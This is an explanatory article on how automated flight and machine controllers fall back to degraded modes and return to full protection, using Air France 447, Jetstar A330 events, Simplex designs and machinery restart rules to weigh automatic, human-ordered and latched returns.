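# Returning from degraded control modes to full protection in automated and learned controllers

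## Degraded control modes and the ways back from them

Many automatic control systems have a normal mode that uses all their sensors and functions, and some of them keep the machine within safe limits whatever its operator commands. When such a system detects that a sensor or computer has failed, it switches to a simpler mode that needs less information and provides less protection. The simpler mode is called a degraded mode, the switch to it a fallback, and the switch back to normal a return. (Aviation texts often call the fallback a "reversion", which could also mean the return.) A return requires evidence that the failed part has recovered, but a faulty sensor can look healthy for a while. Most documented cases come from airliners, but anyone who builds a learned controller with a simpler fallback mode must also decide when it should return to normal.

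### Fly-by-wire and envelope protection

In older aircraft, the pilot's controls pull on cables, which move the control surfaces directly or through hydraulic valves. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces. Airbus introduced the first digital fly-by-wire system in an airliner in the late 1980s (Niedermeier and Lambregts, *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control*). The control law is the rule the computers use to turn a stick movement into a surface movement.

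On the Airbus A330, a long-haul twin-engined jet, pulling the stick back does not command an elevator angle. It commands a load factor, the ratio of lift to weight that a pilot feels as "g". If the pilot lets go, the computers hold 1 g and the aircraft carries on along roughly the same path. The quantity behind this behaviour is C\* ("C-star"), a blend of load factor and pitch rate:

C\* = Δn + (V₀ / g) · q

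Here Δn is the change in load factor at the pilot's seat, q is the pitch rate (how fast the nose rises or falls), g is gravitational acceleration, and V₀ is a fixed speed of about 240 knots at which the two terms have equal weight. Airbus uses a variant in which the weight on pitch rate changes with airspeed. The computers add up the difference between the commanded and measured values over time and move the elevator to remove it.

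The C\* sum does not penalise a wrong airspeed. A conventional aircraft that slows below its trimmed speed lowers its nose and regains speed, but under C\* the aircraft holds its path and lets the speed drift. Niedermeier and Lambregts explain that a C\* law therefore does not by itself meet the certification rule on speed stability. Airbus met the intent of the rule with envelope protection, which is logic that keeps the aircraft within safe limits of angle of attack, speed, attitude and load, whatever the pilot commands. At the edges of the permitted range, this logic restores the stability that C\* removes.

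The most important protection limits the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Above a critical value, the wing stalls and loses lift. When the A330 comes close to that value, the control law switches the stick from commanding load factor to commanding angle of attack, with full back stick giving a maximum below the stall. Other protections hold pitch between 30 degrees nose-up and 15 degrees nose-down and cap bank at 67 degrees, according to *Flight Control Laws* in the online aviation-safety reference SKYbrary.

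Niedermeier and Lambregts cite 27 stall accidents in transport operations between 1993 and 2008, which killed 848 people. None involved a fly-by-wire aircraft, but the count is not adjusted for how many flights each kind of aircraft made, so it does not measure the size of the benefit. Soon after that period, two fly-by-wire aircraft stalled and crashed, and in both, bad sensor data kept the protection from working properly.

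### Why protections need trusted air data

A pitot probe, a tube that faces forward into the airflow, measures total pressure. Ports on the fuselage measure static pressure, and the computers calculate airspeed and Mach number from the two. If ice crystals block the tube, the measured total pressure can fall towards the static pressure, making every value that depends on it wrong. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigators' account of the loss of Air France 447, gives the example of an A330-200 flying at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8 whose iced probe produces a Mach number of 0.3. The computed airspeed is 97 knots instead of 272, the computed altitude drops by about 300 feet, and the computed outside air temperature rises from −54 to −31 °C.

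False values shift the limits calculated from them. The A330's stall warning threshold, for example, falls as Mach number rises, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle of attack at high speed. A falsely low Mach number raises the threshold to about 10 degrees, which can silence the warning at angles where it should sound.

The flight control computers guard against faulty airspeed readings by voting, which normally means taking the median of three. If one reading strays too far from the other two, the computers discard it and average the remaining pair. If those two then differ too much, the computers reject both and leave normal law. They also leave normal law when the voted airspeed falls by more than 30 knots in one second, a deceleration of about 1.6 g, which is far more than an airliner produces by slowing down in cruise.

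Voting among sensors works as long as faults affect one sensor at a time and can be recognized as faults. Near Perpignan in 2008, two of an A320's three angle-of-attack vanes froze in place and gave matching readings, so the computers rejected the third, which was correct. When the crew deliberately slowed down to check the protection, it never acted, and the aircraft stalled. In the same year, near Learmonth in Australia, spikes in the angle-of-attack signal passed an A330's checks as valid, and the protection twice pitched the aircraft sharply down in level cruise. Niedermeier and Lambregts describe both events. A protection that runs on bad data can fail to act or act for no reason, which is the argument for disabling it when the data are in doubt.

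### What the A330 and the Boeing 777 give up

The A330 has two main levels below normal law, alternate law and direct law, and alternate law has two versions. In alternate 1, the stick still commands roll rate and the load-factor and bank limits remain, but the pitch-attitude limit and full stall protection are lost. In place of full stall protection, the law adds a nose-down demand at low speed. This demand is based on airspeed rather than angle of attack, and the pilot cannot rely on it as a hard limit. SKYbrary lists a fault in the tailplane or one elevator among the causes of alternate 1.

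Alternate 2 follows more serious failures, such as two failed air data units or both engines stopping. The stick now moves the ailerons and spoilers directly, and the bank limit no longer applies. Without airspeed data, the low-speed nose-down demand also stops working, which leaves the pilot with a spoken stall warning.

In pitch, however, alternate law is still a C\* law, so the aircraft holds its path and lets its speed drift, but without the protections that Airbus added to compensate. The handling is awkward because the aircraft neither tends to recover its speed, as a conventional one would, nor prevents a stall, as an A330 in normal law would.

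Direct law ends that mixture. Each surface moves in proportion to the stick, no protection remains, and the pilot has to trim by hand. It takes the loss of all three inertial units or all three primary computers, or a similarly severe combination, to bring it on. Beneath it lies a mechanical backup, through the trim wheel and rudder pedals, which exists only to keep the aircraft level while the crew reset the computers after a total loss of power. (The A330 also changes its law in every healthy flight, for instance to a landing mode at 100 feet. Those changes follow the phase of flight and have no fault behind them, so they are not fallbacks.)

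Boeing's protections leave the pilot more authority. On the 777, the control column pushes back harder as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed the limit. Boeing also adds an airspeed-error term to C\*, so the aircraft tends to return to the speed the pilot has trimmed. When the three primary flight computers cannot support normal mode, they automatically switch to secondary mode, which uses simpler calculations and drops the autopilot, envelope protection and some damping. If all three fail or stop communicating, the system enters direct mode, in which the units that drive the control surfaces bypass them. The pilots can also select direct mode with a switch.

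Descriptions of these modes give much less detail about the return from them than about the entry. SKYbrary lists the causes that put a 777 into secondary or direct mode but states no rule for leaving secondary mode in flight, and its account of the A330's alternate and direct laws also omits the return rule. Because the return rule is a separate piece of design, readers cannot infer from a list of modes whether a system will return on its own.

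### Four ways back

The A330 uses several return rules side by side, and one episode of pitot icing can bring three of them into play.

The flight director, a pair of crossbars on the pilot's display that show which way to steer, disappears when fewer than two air data units or fewer than two inertial units are valid. It returns automatically once at least two of each have been valid for about one second, unless someone has switched it off. It returns in heading and vertical-speed modes, which may differ from its previous modes.

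Airbus requires a pilot to re-engage the autopilot and the automatic thrust control. The same computers check the same data and make the functions available again, but a pilot has to press a button to engage them. The pilot may not have any more information than the computers do. During the Air France 447 investigation, the BEA studied thirteen earlier cases of airspeed loss in cruise on A330s and A340s. Crews reconnected the autopilot during the event in seven of them, and in two of those seven the airspeeds agreed with each other but were wrong. The investigators noted that seeing the flight director crossbars reappear could lead a crew to re-engage the autopilot quickly. When one function returns automatically, it can therefore prompt a pilot to re-engage another too early.

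In twelve of the thirteen cases, alternate law lasted until the end of the flight, although the longest continuous run of invalid speeds was three minutes and twenty seconds. This is called latching, which means holding a degraded mode after its cause has gone, until a specified reset, often on the ground. In the thirteenth case alternate law was temporary, so not every fallback latches, and latching must depend on some condition. Latching can also be partial. The Wise Pilot's *Abnormal Attitudes Law*, a page of pilots' notes, describes a special law that takes over in extreme attitudes, such as a bank beyond 125 degrees. This law disengages when the aircraft is back within normal limits, but degraded conditions then remain for the rest of the flight.

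Changing modes can itself disturb the aircraft, which is one reason to wait until it is on the ground. An airworthiness directive from the US Department of Transportation for the A330 and A340 deals with resets of the primary flight control computers at take-off. Simulator trials had shown that if one computer was already out of action and the other two reset as the nose lifted, the aircraft could, in the worst case, temporarily use the wrong control law and briefly lose elevator control.

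The remaining way is to replace the lost data, so that the system never leaves the normal mode. The vote among three sensors already does this for a single fault. It fails when one cause, such as ice, strikes all three, and a replacement then has to come from different physics. Airspeed, for instance, follows from the lift equation if the aircraft's weight is known:

V = √( 2nW / (ρ S C) )

where n is the load factor, W the weight, ρ the air density, S the wing area and C the lift coefficient, which depends on the angle of attack (and, at cruise speeds, on Mach number, so that a computer has to solve for both together). The estimate needs no pitot probe. It does need the angle-of-attack vanes, and Perpignan showed that those can freeze too.

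With replacement, the return decision applies to sensors rather than modes, because the system still has to decide which sources it may use again. In 2005 a Boeing 777 climbing out of Perth pitched up to nearly 20 degrees after a backup accelerometer failed. Niedermeier and Lambregts report that a design error in the fault-detection software had put back into use another accelerometer, which the software had already excluded after an earlier failure.

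### Three cases with different risks

When an airliner that has lost its air data returns to full protection, the pilot regains stall protection, but that protection again depends on sensors that may still be wrong. Both returning and staying in the degraded mode can be fatal. The BEA puts the usual duration of pitot icing at one or two minutes, so an aircraft latched in the degraded mode may fly for hours without stall protection after its air data have recovered. An aircraft that returns too early may pitch down on a false reading.

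In a Simplex architecture, a design for using a controller that nobody can fully verify, the degraded mode is safer than the normal one. The normal controller may be a learned one, typically a trained neural network, and it controls the machine because it performs better. A monitor switches control to a simpler, verified backup before the machine leaves the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup can still keep it safe. Returning to the normal controller improves performance, but that controller has no safety proof. Staying in the backup means losing speed or range, or abandoning the task, but the machine remains safe as long as the assumptions behind the backup's proof hold.

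Some learned controllers have no such backup. For example, a drone might have a neural network that flies within limits on tilt and speed, and a fallback that passes the operator's commands straight to the motors without limits. If a sensor fault triggers the fallback, the drone is unprotected for as long as it stays in that mode, much like the airliner. But returning to the network would give control to an unverified controller, as in a Simplex design, and both the network and its limits would depend on the sensor that has just failed.

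| | Airliner without trusted air data | Simplex design | Learned controller with unprotected fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mode | Certified law with envelope protection | Learned controller under a monitor | Learned controller inside limits |
| Degraded mode | Pilot flies with few protections or none | Verified backup | Simple control, no limits |
| A return restores | Protection | Performance | Performance and protection |
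| A return risks | Protection that acts on false data | Control by an unverified controller | Both |
| Staying costs | No hard limit against a stall | Performance | No limits of any kind |

A rule that suits one column can be dangerous in another. Latching until a human has inspected the system is a sound default for a Simplex design whose backup can safely stop or land the machine, but for the drone it would prolong the mode in which a crash is most likely.

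## Why Air France 447 never returned to full protection

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes of an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for 29 seconds, and after about a minute all the displayed speeds agreed again. The flight controls nevertheless stayed in alternate 2 law, without full stall protection, for the rest of the flight. The pilot flying stalled the aircraft, and it fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

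Air France 447 never returned to full protection because the flight could not meet the conditions Airbus had set for that return. The recorded speeds show how the rule worked that night and provide a way to test the claim that an automatic return would have prevented the stall.

### From icing to impact

Pitot probes have electric heaters that cope with most ice. In some high-altitude clouds, ice crystals bounce off the outside of the probe without leaving visible frost, but others enter the tube. If they arrive faster than the heater can melt them and the drain holes can clear the tube, they build up and obstruct the airflow. The obstruction disappears when the aircraft reaches air with fewer crystals, so the BEA describes the fault as temporary and reversible.

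The captain left the cockpit at about 2:00 UTC to rest. The two copilots were cruising at 35,000 feet and about Mach 0.8 in slight turbulence. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control, and the copilot in the right-hand seat took over. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the speed on the standby instrument fell a few moments later. The voted airspeed dropped by more than the limit of 30 knots in one second, and the computers changed from normal law to alternate 2. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other copilot said that they had lost the speeds and mentioned alternate law.

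The crew therefore knew what had failed, but neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. According to BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), neither had received high-altitude training in that procedure or in manual flying. The pilot flying moved the stick from side to side almost as far as it would go and raised the nose to 11 degrees. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed.

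When the left speed reading recovered at 2:10:36, it showed 223 knots, and the aircraft had climbed above 37,000 feet. Fifteen seconds later the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept pulling back on the sidestick. Alternate law trims pitch automatically, so the tailplane moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there.

The standby speed recovered at about 2:11:06, reading 185 knots, and all the displayed speeds then agreed for more than half a minute. But the aircraft was close to the top of its climb, at about 38,000 feet, and its angle of attack reached 16 degrees. The captain came back into the cockpit at 2:11:42, and soon afterwards every recorded speed became invalid again. This time the stall was the cause, because air no longer flows straight into the probes at an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The aircraft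 fell at about 10,000 feet per minute with its nose up until the recording ended at 2:14:28.

| Time | Left speed | Standby speed | Control law and events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2:10:05 | About 275 kt | Valid | Normal law, autopilot on |
| 2:10:05 and the next few seconds | Falls to 60 kt | Falls soon after | Autopilot off; change to alternate 2 |
| About 2:10:15 | Wrong | Wrong | Alternate 2 latches |
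| 2:10:36 | Valid, 223 kt | Wrong | Alternate 2; aircraft still climbing |
| 2:10:51 | Valid | Wrong | Continuous stall warning begins |
| About 2:11:06 | Valid | Valid, 185 kt | Alternate 2; aircraft stalling |
| Soon after 2:11:42 | Invalid | Invalid | Stall warning stops |
| 2:14:28 | – | – | Impact, still in alternate 2 |

The standby speed was wrong for 54 seconds. The flight recorder did not store the right-hand speed, but according to *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009*, an online summary of the accident, the right-hand display was wrong for up to 61 seconds. The standby speed recovered 61 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and by then the right-hand display was using data from the standby probe, so the ice may have cleared from the right-hand probe earlier.

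### The ten-second test

The clearest official statement of the return rule comes from the investigation of a different flight. ATSB's *Unreliable airspeed indication 710 km south of Guam* (2011), a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, deals with an A330 that lost its airspeed readings in cloud five months after the Air France accident. Ten seconds after the fall that triggered alternate law, the flight control computers compare the voted airspeed with its value before the fall. If the two differ by less than 50 knots, normal law returns:

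|V(t₀ + 10 s) − V(t₀ − 1 s)| < 50 kt

Here V is the voted airspeed and t₀ is the time of the fall. The ATSB does not say exactly how long before the fall the computers take the reference speed. The figure of one second comes from a reply to bowlsclub (2012), in *AF447 FLIGHT CONTROL LAWS*, a discussion on the pilots' forum PPRuNe. According to the same reply, a latched alternate law resets only on the ground, with the hydraulic systems depressurised and the primary flight control computers reset. These reset details come from a forum post and need confirmation from an official source.

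The rule has better support. A 2019 thread on Aviation Stack Exchange, *Why did AF447 never return to normal law?*, quotes the same 50-knot limit from Bill Palmer's book *Understanding Air France 447*. Palmer also writes that the law locks for the rest of the flight if the speed is outside the limit, and that the median speed on Air France 447 fell from 274 to 52 knots within three seconds.

The speed was about 275 knots before the readings fell, so normal law could return only if the voted speed was above about 225 knots at roughly 2:10:15. Counting back from the recovery times, the left reading was wrong from about 2:10:07 and the standby reading from about 2:10:12. With two of the three readings far too low, the voted speed, their median, was also too low, whatever the third reading was. The test therefore failed, and alternate law latched about twenty seconds before the left speed recovered.

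Pitot icing usually lasts a minute or two, much longer than ten seconds, so the rule restores normal law after a brief disturbance but latches alternate law after most icing.

Repeating the same test later would not have helped. The left reading was correct at 2:10:36, but it was 223 knots, 52 below the original speed. (The BEA's 2011 summary gave 215 knots, which is 60 below.) By 2:11:06 the difference had grown to 90 knots. The aircraft had slowed down, so it would have failed the test even with correct data. The comparison makes sense within the first ten seconds, because an airliner does not normally lose 50 knots that fast. Even in this climb, the average loss was about 17 knots every ten seconds. After half a minute, however, a low reading may mean either a blocked probe or an aircraft close to stalling, which is when protection is needed most.

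The flight control computers also had a reason besides airspeed to treat their data as unreliable. The ATSB notes that the maintenance messages from Air France 447 included one for a disagreement among the air data units, which appears when the computers have rejected one source and the remaining two then disagree. A designer who relaxed the 50-knot comparison would still have had to decide when the computers should accept the rejected units again.

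### Return rules for the other functions

While the control law stayed latched, other functions on the same aircraft came and went under their own rules.

| Function | Condition for loss | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|
| Flight director bars | Fewer than two valid air data or inertial units | Two of each valid for about one second; automatic |
| Autopilot and automatic thrust | Loss of the same data | Valid data, and a pilot presses a button |
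| Normal law | Voted speed falls by more than 30 kt in one second | Voted speed within 50 kt of its earlier value after ten seconds; otherwise none in flight |
| Stall warning | All three measured speeds below 60 kt | Measured speed above 60 kt; automatic |

The flight director came back most easily. Its bars return in vertical-speed mode, which normally takes the current rate of climb or descent as its target. If the aircraft is climbing steeply when the bars reappear, they can direct the pilot to keep climbing. On Air France 447, the bars disappeared and reappeared several times. The BEA could not establish whether the pilot flying followed them, but it found that their commands conflicted with what a pilot has to do when the stall warning sounds.

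The investigators recommended that EASA, the European aviation regulator, require a review of how the flight director bars reappear, including when a pilot should have to switch them back on. They also recommended that the bars either disappear or show suitable orders during a stall warning. Both recommendations concern a function that returned too readily. The investigators' summary of the accident's causes includes the change to alternate law but not the failure of normal law to return.

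The stall warning depends on the angle-of-attack vanes, which need a steady airflow to give a valid reading. The air data units therefore treat the angle of attack as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, and an invalid angle cannot set off the warning. Airbus chose this logic to avoid false alarms, but it did not suit an aircraft falling at 10,000 feet per minute. The measured speeds were below 60 knots only because the air was meeting the probes at such a steep angle. The warning stopped after 54 seconds, although the aircraft was by then more deeply stalled than before.

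About half a minute later, the pilot flying began to correct the stall by pushing the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid and the stall warning, which had been silent while he held the nose up, started again. Neither pilot ever mentioned the warning, so the cockpit recording does not show whether this sequence misled them. The BEA recommended that EASA require a review of how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds. One possible change is to keep an active warning on until valid data show a safe angle of attack, instead of silencing it when data are missing.

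### How similar flights ended

BEA's *Interim Report n°2 on the accident on 1st June 2009*, which investigators wrote before they had the recorders, covers thirteen comparable flights. Twelve of them also ended in alternate law, but all thirteen aircraft stayed within their flight envelopes. Apart from deliberate descents, their altitude generally varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. Five crews chose to descend after a stall warning, one of them by 3,500 feet. Every crew was later able to use the autopilot and automatic thrust again.

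Four of those crews did not recognise the failure as a case of unreliable airspeed. The investigators found no sign in the recordings or the pilots' accounts that anyone had carried out the memory items, the opening steps of the unreliable airspeed procedure, which pilots learn by heart. But the pilots held a cruise attitude or descended, which does not use up speed the way a steep climb does. The stall warning sounded on nine of the flights, but it followed clear movements of the controls only once. In the other cases, turbulence had briefly raised the angle of attack above the low threshold that applies in alternate law at cruise speed.

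An A330 can therefore be flown in latched alternate law, and Air France 447 differed from the other cases mainly in its pilot's stick inputs. The latch mattered because it removed the protection against those inputs. The thirteen cases are not a random sample. The BEA could study only events with a crew report, recorded data and a maintenance report, and crews may be less likely to report an event that ends within seconds. The true share of events in which normal law returned could therefore be higher than one in thirteen.

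Two events on one Australian aircraft show both outcomes of the ten-second test. In March 2009, a Jetstar A330 was flying from Japan to Australia when the captain's airspeed reading dropped to zero and the autopilot disconnected. The event was brief and the alternate law message did not stay on, so the ATSB concluded that the controls had returned to normal law. It relied on maintenance messages and the crew's memory because no flight recorder data survived.

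The October event on the same aircraft, which prompted the investigation, is much better documented. The captain's airspeed reading fell from about 250 knots to 50 at 15:37:17 and was back to normal five seconds later. The controls had meanwhile changed to alternate law, and they stayed in it until the aircraft landed 4 hours and 40 minutes after the event. According to the ATSB, the voted speed must therefore have been at least 50 knots too low at about 15:37:31, when the computers made their comparison. The captain's reading was correct by then, so the other two must both have been low.

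The other functions had recovered much sooner. The flight directors came back at 15:37:24, because the flight guidance computers had at least two consistent speeds. Seven seconds later the voted speed in the flight control computers was badly wrong. Either another probe had become blocked in those seven seconds or the readings that agreed at 15:37:24 were both false. The crew re-engaged the autopilot at 15:37:35, and it disconnected forty seconds later when the speeds disagreed again. If the control law had returned as quickly as the flight directors did, it could soon have dropped out again.

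These events had been happening for years. GSAC's *Indicateurs de vitesse* (2001), a French airworthiness directive, cited operators' reports of abrupt changes in indicated speed during cruise in severe icing and made new crew procedures compulsory. Later that year, the French authorities ordered airlines to replace one model of pitot probe with either of two others, made by the companies now called Goodrich and Thales. Airbus counted 36 events between November 2003 and August 2009 in which it believed ice had blocked at least two probes. The ATSB reports that 27 of those aircraft had the Thales model also used on Air France 447, and only two were known to have the Goodrich model, although most of the A330 and A340 fleet used it.

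After the accident, EASA ordered the replacement of the Thales probes. This made icing less frequent but did not rule it out, since both Jetstar events happened with Goodrich probes. The certification tests had concentrated on supercooled water, which is liquid below its freezing point. All thirteen events in the BEA's study happened in conditions outside the official test range, and twelve were also outside the wider range Airbus had used. The investigators recommended that EASA find out what high-altitude clouds contain and change the certification criteria accordingly.

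The aircraft's certification also relied on a judgement about how well pilots would cope. Airbus had classed inconsistent airspeeds as a "major" failure, which significantly reduces safety margins or the crew's ability to cope but ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Airbus and EASA confirmed this classification in 2009, and most of the recorded events fit it. But it depends on the crew being able to fly safely in alternate law. The ATSB found that most of Jetstar's A330 pilots had come from the smaller A320 without any training for unreliable airspeed. The two Air France copilots had not practised it at cruising altitude. If a control law latches, the pilots have to make up for the missing protection themselves for hours, so the safety case for latching depends partly on their training.

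### Would automatic return have prevented the stall?

In the Stack Exchange thread *Why did AF447 never return to normal law?*, the questioner makes the case for automatic return. The questioner writes that the airspeed data were all valid again after only about a minute, while the aircraft was still climbing and about thirty seconds from a stall, and that normal law would then have recovered it quickly.

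The recorded times do not support this version. At 2:11:05, one minute after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning had been sounding for 14 seconds, and the BEA found that the aircraft had already left its flight envelope. The thirty seconds are roughly right only if counted from 2:10:36, when the left airspeed reading recovered. The continuous stall warning began 15 seconds after that, and the aircraft was outside its envelope in less than 30 seconds.

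In those seconds, a working protection would very probably have prevented the stall. If an A330 pilot in normal law holds the stick fully back with too little thrust to stay level, the aircraft descends but does not stall. The recorded angle of attack was only about 4 degrees shortly after the left speed recovered. If normal law had been active with reliable data, the pilot's nose-up input would have raised the angle of attack only to its limit.

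It is less certain that the protection would have had sound data. It needs the angle of attack, which the vanes were still measuring, but its safe limit also depends on Mach number, and therefore on the pitot probes. Between 2:10:36 and 2:11:06, the left speed reading was correct and the standby reading was wrong, so the median of the three speeds depended on the right-hand probe. If that probe had cleared, the median was correct. If it was still blocked, the median was one of the two false values, which would have set the limit too high, and the protection might have acted only after the wing had begun to stall. The recorder did not store the right-hand speed, so the published record does not show whether the probe had cleared.

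If the aircraft had returned to normal law after 2:11:06, its three airspeed readings would have been consistent, but it would already have been stalling. Envelope protection is designed to prevent stalls, and the investigation did not show that it could have recovered an aircraft from an angle of attack of 16 degrees or more. Shortly after 2:11:42, the airspeeds became invalid again, and from then on normal law would have had no usable data.

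Another commenter in the same thread, alephzero, raised a different objection, that the crew could see airspeeds again but could not tell whether they were correct, so trying to restore normal law would have added another unknown. The BEA's study supports this point, since two of its crews re-engaged the autopilot on matching but false speeds. *A340 Unreliable Speed Indication*, a set of training slides for A330 and A340 pilots, also warns that all the speed indications may be consistent and equally unreliable.

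Another commenter, Henning Makholm, pointed out a weakness of latching. A crew may have to land in alternate law hours after the original problem has gone, and he asked what normal law adds if that is safe enough. The Jetstar aircraft flew on in alternate law in this way, and nothing went wrong. Normal law adds nothing on most such flights, because most pilots do not hold the nose up through a stall warning. It would have mattered on Air France 447, but the latch gave the crew no way to restore it in flight.

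The computed wind can help show whether the airspeeds are sound, so the objection that nobody could know is also somewhat too strong. The inertial units measure the aircraft's speed over the ground without using the pitot probes, and the computers subtract true airspeed from it to obtain the wind. In the BEA's worked example, an iced probe on an A330 in cruise turns a real headwind of 30 knots into an apparent tailwind of 249 knots. When the probe clears, the computed wind becomes believable again. A computer could have checked for this change within 15 seconds, though two copilots struggling to control the aircraft could hardly have done so.

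## Choosing between automatic return, human-ordered return and no return

One flight is not enough to judge a return rule. Airbus's ten-second test left Air France 447 without stall protection, but it kept the Jetstar A330 in alternate law when its airspeeds disagreed again about a minute later. A designer has to choose the rule in advance, for every flight on which the fault may occur. The rule can fail by restoring full protection while the fault is still present, or by keeping the controller in the degraded mode after the fault has gone.

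### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability, at the moment of decision, that the fault persists. L(wrong return) is the loss to expect if the system returns and the fault is still there. L(staying) is the loss to expect if the system stays in the degraded mode although the fault has gone. Both include only the harm that the mistake adds, so a correct return and a correct decision to stay count as zero. Automatic return has the lower expected loss when

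p × L(wrong return) < (1 − p) × L(staying)

Solving for p gives the limit below which the system should return:

p < L(staying) / (L(staying) + L(wrong return))

If a wrong return does 20 times as much harm as staying in the degraded mode unnecessarily, returning is justified only when the probability p that the return is wrong is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the limit is 50%.

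L(staying) is the expected loss per minute multiplied by the time until the system could next return. For a control law that latches until landing, that time is the rest of the flight. The table applies this to an airliner that has lost its protections. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from accident data. One unit is the expected loss from one minute of cruise without protection.

| Moment of decision | Cost of staying until landing | Cost of a wrong return | Limit on p |
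|---|---|---|---|
| Three and a half hours before final approach | 210 × 1 + 3 × 10 = 240 | 4,800 | 4.8% |
| One hour before final approach | 60 × 1 + 3 × 10 = 90 | 4,800 | 1.8% |
| Start of final approach | 3 × 10 = 30 | 48,000 | 0.06% |

In the table, the assumed danger of a minute without protection is ten times as high on final approach as in cruise, because the aircraft is slow and has little height in which to recover from a stall. The assumed harm from a false nose-down command is also ten times as high, for the same reason. But only three minutes of flight remain, so restoring protection can prevent very little harm. A designer could therefore allow a return to full protection in cruise but forbid it on approach.

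The phase of flight indicates only the average harm from staying in the degraded mode. If an aircraft is slowing towards a stall with its nose up, another half minute in that mode may be nearly as harmful as a wrong return, and the limit on p rises towards 50%. But p is then harder to estimate, as on Air France 447, because a low airspeed reading may be correct.

Certification authorities also limit how often each severe failure may occur, whatever the average loss. If a wrong return could destroy the aircraft, wrong returns must be rare enough to meet that limit as well as the inequality.

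### A decision procedure

A designer can turn the inequality into a return rule by working through five questions for each fault and each phase of operation.

1. What does a minute in the degraded mode cost in this phase, and how long is it until the system could next return?
2. What would a wrong return cost in this phase, allowing for the chance that someone can undo it in time? Together with the cost of staying, this sets the limit on p.
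3. Is the fault of a kind that clears? Ice melts and a voltage dip passes, but a broken wire stays broken. If the fault needs a repair, the degraded mode should latch until someone has made it.
4. How good is the evidence that the fault has cleared? If it brings p below the limit, the system can return automatically.
5. If p is still above the limit, does a human have the time to decide and information that the system lacks? If so, the human should order the return. If not, the system should stay in the degraded mode and check again for as long as new evidence could change the answer.

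The probability that a return is wrong, p, is usually the hardest value to estimate. For pitot icing, the BEA's earlier cases allow a crude estimate. Crews re-engaged the autopilot in seven of them, and in two of those seven the airspeeds matched but were false. Taken at face value, this puts p at 2/7, or 29%, when the speeds agree. A return then makes sense only if a wrong return does less than two and a half times as much harm as staying in the degraded mode. Seven cases are too few for a firm figure, and these crews were re-engaging an autopilot, not a control law. Even so, agreement between the speeds is probably not enough for a designer who needs p to be no higher than 4.8%.

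Designers can rarely prove from service experience that p is low. To be 95% confident that p is below 4.8%, a designer would need 62 independent events in a row in which the data passed the check and were sound, because (20/21)⁶² is just under 0.05. The 0.06% limit on final approach would require about 4,800. Airbus counted only 36 icing events in nearly six years. Designers therefore have to justify a low p mainly by how the check works, for instance by whether it uses a sensor that the same ice cannot affect.

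A human order has to pass the same test. With p at 2/7, the odds of a persisting fault are 2 to 5, and the first row of the table requires odds of 1 to 20. A human check would have to uncover seven of every eight persisting faults to reach that. In cruise, the time the check takes hardly matters, since two minutes loses 2 units out of 240. But a pilot who sees only the same three airspeeds as the computers will uncover few faults that the computers have missed, so requiring a button press adds delay and almost no evidence.

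### Machinery: a person checks that nobody is in danger

US workplace rules require employers to prevent woodworking machines from restarting by themselves after a power failure where that could injure the operator, according to Safety+Health's *Do your machines have anti-restart protection?*. The usual safeguard is a magnetic starter, whose contacts separate when the power fails and stay apart until someone presses the start button. The fault has clearly gone once the power is back, but a restart could still injure a circular saw operator who reached towards the blade during the outage. The p in the inequality therefore has to cover everything that would make a return unsafe, including changes that happened while the system was in its degraded mode.

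The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies this principle to machinery in general. It requires a deliberate human act to restart a machine after a stoppage, whatever the cause. Releasing an emergency stop must only permit a restart, not trigger one. However, a machine in automatic mode may restart without human intervention if this does not lead to a hazardous situation.

ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, separates the reset from the start. DGUV's *Manuelle Rückstelleinrichtung der Rückstellfunktion nach DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2015), an information sheet from the German accident insurers, reproduces the relevant clause from the 2006 edition. After a protective device has stopped the machine, the stop must hold until conditions are safe for a restart. Where the risk assessment calls for a manual reset, someone must operate a separate device, and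 the reset may work only if all the safety functions and protective devices are working. The reset must not set anything in motion; it only allows the controls to accept a separate start command.

DGUV considers a manual reset necessary for interlocked guards and for light curtains or pressure mats that a person can step past. For example, a light curtain at the entrance to a robot's work area detects somebody walking in but shows clear again once that person is inside. The curtain has no fault, but its signal does not show whether the area is empty, which a person at the reset button can check by looking.

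Under the Machinery Regulation, the operator must also be able to make sure from each control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or the controls must prevent a start while somebody is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning before it starts, early enough for anyone in the danger zone to leave or stop it. A remote supervisor may start an autonomous mobile machine only while they can see its movement and working area, directly or through a device such as a camera.

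Staying stopped usually only reduces production, while a wrong restart can maim or kill someone, so the acceptable probability of a wrong restart is very low. Requiring a human to order the restart helps because a person can see what the sensors miss.

If the sensors cover the whole danger area, the machine may return without a human order. A mechanical power press shapes metal between two dies, and a light curtain prevents it from closing on the operator's hands. OSHA's *Presence sensing device initiation (PSDI)*, a rule from the US workplace safety regulator, allows the press to begin its next stroke by itself once the hands have left the curtain. The rule excludes presses in which a person could pass through the curtain and stand undetected on the other side.

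The curtain must also be far enough from the dies that a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second cannot reach them before the press stops. If the press, curtain and controls together take a quarter of a second to react and stop, including an allowance for brake wear, the distance is at least 40 centimetres. The rule adds an allowance for how far fingers can pass through the beams before the curtain detects them. The distance makes a wrong start less dangerous, because the press can still stop in time if the operator reaches back in.

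Automatic starting also expires if the press makes no stroke within a set time, which may not exceed 30 seconds. The operator then has to reset it by hand. A long pause may mean that the operator has left or started another task, so a clear curtain is weaker evidence than during normal work.

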